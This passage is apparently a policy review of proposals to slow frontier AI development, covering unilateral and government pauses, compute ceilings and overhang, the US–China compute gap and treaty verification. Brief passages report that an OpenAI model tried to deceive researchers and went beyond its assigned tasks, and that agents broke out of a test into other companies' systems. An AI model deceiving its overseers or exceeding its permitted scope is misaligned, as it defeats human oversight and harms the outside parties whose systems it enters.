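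Anthropic used some of the time in ways that match Stein-Perlman's reasons for wanting it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and began moving over 100 more. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the work of finding them. This somewhat supports the idea that stronger models make safety work more productive, though finding security flaws is probably easier to automate than the alignment problems Gloor had in mind.

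The main thing OpenAI gave up was a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which came out earlier in September. Withholding a model shows that OpenAI will give up some revenue for safety, but it doesn't necessarily slow development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that month.

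The case that crunch time has arrived is much stronger than it was in 2023. Agents that break out of a test and into other companies' systems have at least nearly dangerous capabilities, which was Stein-Perlman's warning sign. METR found the kind of speed-up that the critical-windows proposal suggests watching for. Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", although he says AI can't yet build its successors without people. There is still little evidence that alignment research has become much more productive. If crunch time has begun, a joint slowdown now is the scenario Stein-Perlman called great, and waiting would leave labs less of that period to extend.

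### Whether one lab should stop first

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. However, the leading labs have not agreed on a joint slowdown. That fall, Scott Alexander argued against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the idea that people at a lab they consider reckless should stop work and warn the world.

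Alexander's preferences are close to Stein-Perlman's. He ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander's fallback, as Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is for careful companies to build as large a lead as they can, use it for safety, and release their model just before a less careful rival would beat them. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate.

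Stein-Perlman's advice was milder, since he wanted careful labs to stay at the frontier, not to speed up. But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Stein-Perlman notes that one lab's progress tends to boost others. If a leading lab stopped, that boost would end, so its pause might delay dangerous AI by more than the slight amount Stein-Perlman assumed. The lab also wouldn't necessarily become irrelevant, since Amodei accepts that a lab can still improve its rivals' safety practices when it isn't in the lead, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

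In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a kind of pause that Stein-Perlman's scenarios leave out, in which one lab stops frontier training, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't join. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition. For example, a hypothetical lab with a six-month lead that paused for two months would still be at least four months ahead if nobody followed. If the others did follow, it would have started a joint slowdown.

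Irving admits that companies may find a conditional pause no easier to accept than a simple one. They would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Selective transparency would make the evidence less ambiguous. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by starting to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but a rival considering a pause would need to trust the evaluators' reports.

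## Slowing imposed by governments or treaty

A government can slow every lab in its territory at once, including labs that would never slow down by choice. A careful lab then doesn't have to pause while its domestic rivals carry on, though labs abroad can still do so. Stein-Perlman's assessments of the three remaining scenarios in *How to think about slowing AI* depend mainly on how widely the rules apply and how long they last.

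Stein-Perlman calls an immediate US moratorium bad. He argues that a short one would delay dangerous AI slightly, but progress would be faster for a while after it ended, when models are stronger and time matters more. More labs would reach the frontier, especially outside the US, and he expects them to be less careful than the current leaders. A long moratorium would cause more delay, but labs it didn't cover would eventually overtake the American ones. He makes an exception for a short moratorium that leads to a strong policy regime. One EA Forum reader thought a US moratorium could set a precedent for treaties, and that the US was probably at least one or two years ahead. Stein-Perlman agreed that domestic policy can lead to international law and that this should be taken into account.

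Stein-Perlman rates strong US regulation "good". He has in mind a regulator that would cap the compute used in large training runs, or test models during training and stop any run that failed until the lab could make the model safe. Unlike a short moratorium, this would keep American labs from acting unsafely for as long as the regulation lasted. But labs elsewhere could still take the lead if the United States failed to recruit allies, if American labs moved abroad, or if export controls failed to keep chips from foreign labs. In that case, he thinks the regulation would probably do more harm than good.

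Stein-Perlman calls a strong global treaty "great" because no lab could escape it. But it might collapse and leave progress faster and spread across more labs and countries than if nobody had signed.

### Whether progress catches up after a pause

Critics of slowing often argue that a pause only stores up progress for later. Stein-Perlman calls this potential "overhang", meaning how much labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities, mainly by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. In *Cruxes for overhang*, which AI Impacts also published, he asks how far labs would catch up to their old trend after a pause, rather than just resume their old rate of progress.

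Stein-Perlman's draft post on US policy mentions a training compute ceiling that would double every year. Suppose the ceiling starts at labs' current level, and labs would otherwise increase their training compute tenfold a year.

| | Without a ceiling | With the ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | None |
| After one year | 10 | 2 | 5-fold |
| After two years | 100 | 4 | 25-fold |

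If the government then scrapped the ceiling and labs caught up completely, they would increase training compute 25-fold at once. That jump equals about 17 months of growth at tenfold a year. If compute instead grew fivefold a year, which is closer to the real figure, the gap after two years would be about sixfold.

Labs can catch up rapidly only if the policy ends suddenly or they evade it, and only if they can use the extra compute quickly. A ceiling could end suddenly if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a foreign breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman therefore advises planning what will follow a ceiling, ideally safety tests for large training runs or a limit that rises gradually.

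He also expects catch-up to be incomplete, because labs learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations goes better if the lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Stronger models also speed up research and attract money and talent, and a pause holds back those benefits. In the example above, labs would not immediately regain the capabilities they would have had without the ceiling, even if they could buy all the missing compute.

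Buying the compute would take time. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in compute probably adds about a year to the time needed to bring it into use. But that estimate applies mainly to a lab's total stock of chips. If the ceiling applied only to training runs, a lab could keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch many of those chips to training once the ceiling ended.

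Better algorithms could also widen the gap. One reader suggested that labs with a fixed amount of compute might search harder for efficient methods, which would make them much stronger when compute became available again. Stein-Perlman doubted this because labs already have good reason to look for such methods, but said he would change his mind if people at major labs disagreed.

### The exchange with Belrose, and the search for precedents

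Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) gave overhang much more weight. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys had doubled every two and a half years. Belrose expected governments to leave chip research alone because chips have so many other uses. If the trend continued, hardware would make AI systems 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in capability, which leave researchers no time to correct their mistakes. She also expected alignment research to stagnate if researchers could test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4.

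Stein-Perlman partly agreed, but he thought a rapid increase in training compute would be less likely, smaller and less harmful than Belrose expected. He doubted that the price of chips limited the largest training runs, because he would then have expected someone to have already spent a billion dollars on one. He guessed that labs got sharply diminishing returns when they scaled up by more than a couple of orders of magnitude at once, in which case cheaper chips would not produce the jump Belrose feared.

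Stein-Perlman also valued extra time more than Belrose did. He was more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic that existing research would help with powerful models, so he was willing to accept a small overhang for a moderate delay. He added that a ceiling might never have to end. If it held training compute just below the level needed for human-level AI, labs could still build human-level AI by improving algorithms and using more compute to run their models. The ceiling would not prevent dangerous AI, but keeping it in place would avoid the jump in capabilities that lifting it could cause.

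Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical parallels existed. To look for some, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. He wanted cases of steady growth, a pause with an outside cause and then a rapid return to the old trend.

The closest case Heninger found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, but engineers went on improving engines and developed the jet. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the prewar trend before progress paused again. Optical cables fit the pattern better, but technical difficulties caused their pause, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a government lifts a ban. A reader suggested looking at the naval treaties between the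 world wars. Heninger found figures that seemed to show a surge in the size of the US Navy, but judged the data too unreliable to use.

Heninger suggested reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a "temporary" ban completely. A ban also drives away investors and talented people and reduces demand for the technology's main input, which then improves more slowly. He concluded that overhang is plausible for AI but shouldn't be the default expectation. Few technologies have faced a ban that later ended completely, so the lack of examples is only moderate evidence against overhang. His points about investment and demand also apply less well to a ceiling on training alone, because labs with paying customers would keep earning money and buying chips. The risk of overhang therefore depends a lot on the rule's design and is greatest for a strict ceiling with a fixed end date.

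### What US rules would do to the US lead

Even a permanent ceiling has a drawback if it applies only to American labs. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023) divides this problem into how much a rule would slow US labs relative to foreign ones and how bad that would be.

The relative slowdown depends on how much the required precautions slow labs down. If labs already take these precautions, the rule doesn't slow them down, but it also does little for safety. The relative slowdown also depends on whether other countries adopt the rule, whether the United States can enforce it abroad, and how much foreign labs rely on American research.

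How bad this is depends on how far behind foreign labs are, how many chips they can get and how careful they are. In the post, "China" can stand for any foreign state, even Canada, if a US lab could move there to escape the rules. Stein-Perlman thought questions about such moves and about enforcement abroad were especially important, but he could not answer them. His impressions were that China was very unlikely to follow US rules voluntarily, that leading US labs were much safer than Chinese ones, and that Chinese control of powerful AI would be moderately worse. He gave no evidence for these impressions, although his conclusion depends heavily on his impression about safety.

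Stein-Perlman advised the government to adopt safety measures that don't slow AI development, such as legal liability for harm and reporting of incidents and training runs. He also advised it to slow foreign progress through export controls, better security and limits on sharing research and models. But he guessed that it should avoid slowing the leading labs much. He would change his mind if foreign labs turned out to be further behind than he believed, or if the leading labs seemed less safe relative to others.

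A week later he called strong US regulation good, although a ceiling on training compute is the kind of rule that slows leading labs. The two positions are compatible only if allies join and export controls hold back everyone else, so that the leaders can slow down without being overtaken.

In his unfinished draft on what the US government should do, he also considered an antitrust exemption so that labs could legally cooperate on safety, and a rule confining dangerous research to a closed group of leading labs, though the rule seemed intractable to him. Ideally, the government would audit every large training run and shut down any that failed a safety test. He admitted that good tests didn't exist, and that the only known way to make a model safe was to keep it too weak to cause a catastrophe. He was less worried about China in this draft than in the later post, arguing that Western governments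 and labs could slow China more than themselves, especially by publishing less and improving security.

Some later state legislation resembles his first piece of advice. In May 2026, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from AI labs, similar to laws in California and New York. The companies' support suggests that the bill would barely slow them. By Stein-Perlman's reasoning, it may also add little safety at labs that already write such reports, though it would still constrain less careful ones.

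### The evidence on China in 2026

Axios also reported a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier. In a November newsletter, Parekh wrote that the US lead had grown to nine months, from between three and six. If Chinese labs continued at full speed, a six-month halt in the United States would use up most of a lead that size, which supports Stein-Perlman's verdict against a moratorium.

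China is much further behind in compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to help estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

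But Chinese companies also use chips in other countries remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign computing power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site and close to that of Colossus 2. According to Parekh, the US government and US labs moved in November to cut off rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' outputs.

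Governments could also loosen export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The compute gap makes strong regulation look safer than the eight-month lead alone would suggest. Chinese labs might catch up with American labs that had stopped advancing, but they would struggle to get far ahead without many more chips. The United States would have to maintain its controls, including those on rented computing power, for as long as it held its own labs back.

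Chinese labs also benefit from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and reports increasingly sophisticated uses of the technique. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

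Distillation makes it harder to hold a lead, but because of it, slower American progress would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy. Blocking distillation fits Stein-Perlman's advice to slow foreign progress without slowing American labs. But if the block works, Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, so a later US slowdown will do less to slow China.

This evidence gives Stein-Perlman little reason to drop his advice. He would have to be convinced that foreign labs were further behind than he had thought, and an eight-month lead is short. His other condition is about how safe the leading labs are compared with others. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents are evidence against the leaders' safety, but they don't show that Chinese labs are safer.

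### Defining and verifying a treaty

International coordination mostly avoids the problem of a lost lead. Axios reported in May 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to set up a protocol for AI safety, which he said was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, a US slowdown that used up the lead could also make a treaty harder to reach. A safety protocol is far from the treaty Stein-Perlman has in mind, which would need a workable definition of dangerous AI and strong verification.

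*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an annotated draft treaty for governments that want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. It would restrict large training runs and some kinds of research, and governments would track chips to check compliance. Its numerical thresholds are explicitly guesses that need further study. The commentary suggests that such details might stay out of the treaty, as with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled inspection details with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

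Leaving out the details would make it easier for regulators to revise the definition of dangerous AI, which they would need to do as algorithms improve. Better algorithms let labs build more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed compute limit would gradually allow more dangerous models. But lower limits are harder to enforce. Stein-Perlman notes that monitoring every training run above 10^26 operations is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20, and that any given threshold becomes harder to monitor as the world's supply of compute grows.

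The inspectors' main opponents would be governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that well-resourced states will put substantial effort into evading the rules. It proposes combining several imperfect detection methods and warns that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make verification much harder.

Belrose doubted that countries would give up such large economic and military advantages, and feared the consequences if they did. In replies to readers, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked, compared with 1 or 2 percent for an existential catastrophe from failed alignment. Another participant replied that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. In assessing the treaty, Stein-Perlman mentions only the risk that it would collapse.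 Anyone who accepted Belrose's odds would reject even a treaty that lasted, but a reader who thinks misaligned AI is the far greater danger could accept considerable political risk to prevent it.

For a treaty, overhang matters most if the treaty collapses, since a sudden end would free every lab at once. Strong verification would make collapse less likely by giving each government less reason to suspect the others of cheating. It might also help get a treaty signed, since effective verification has encouraged international agreements before.
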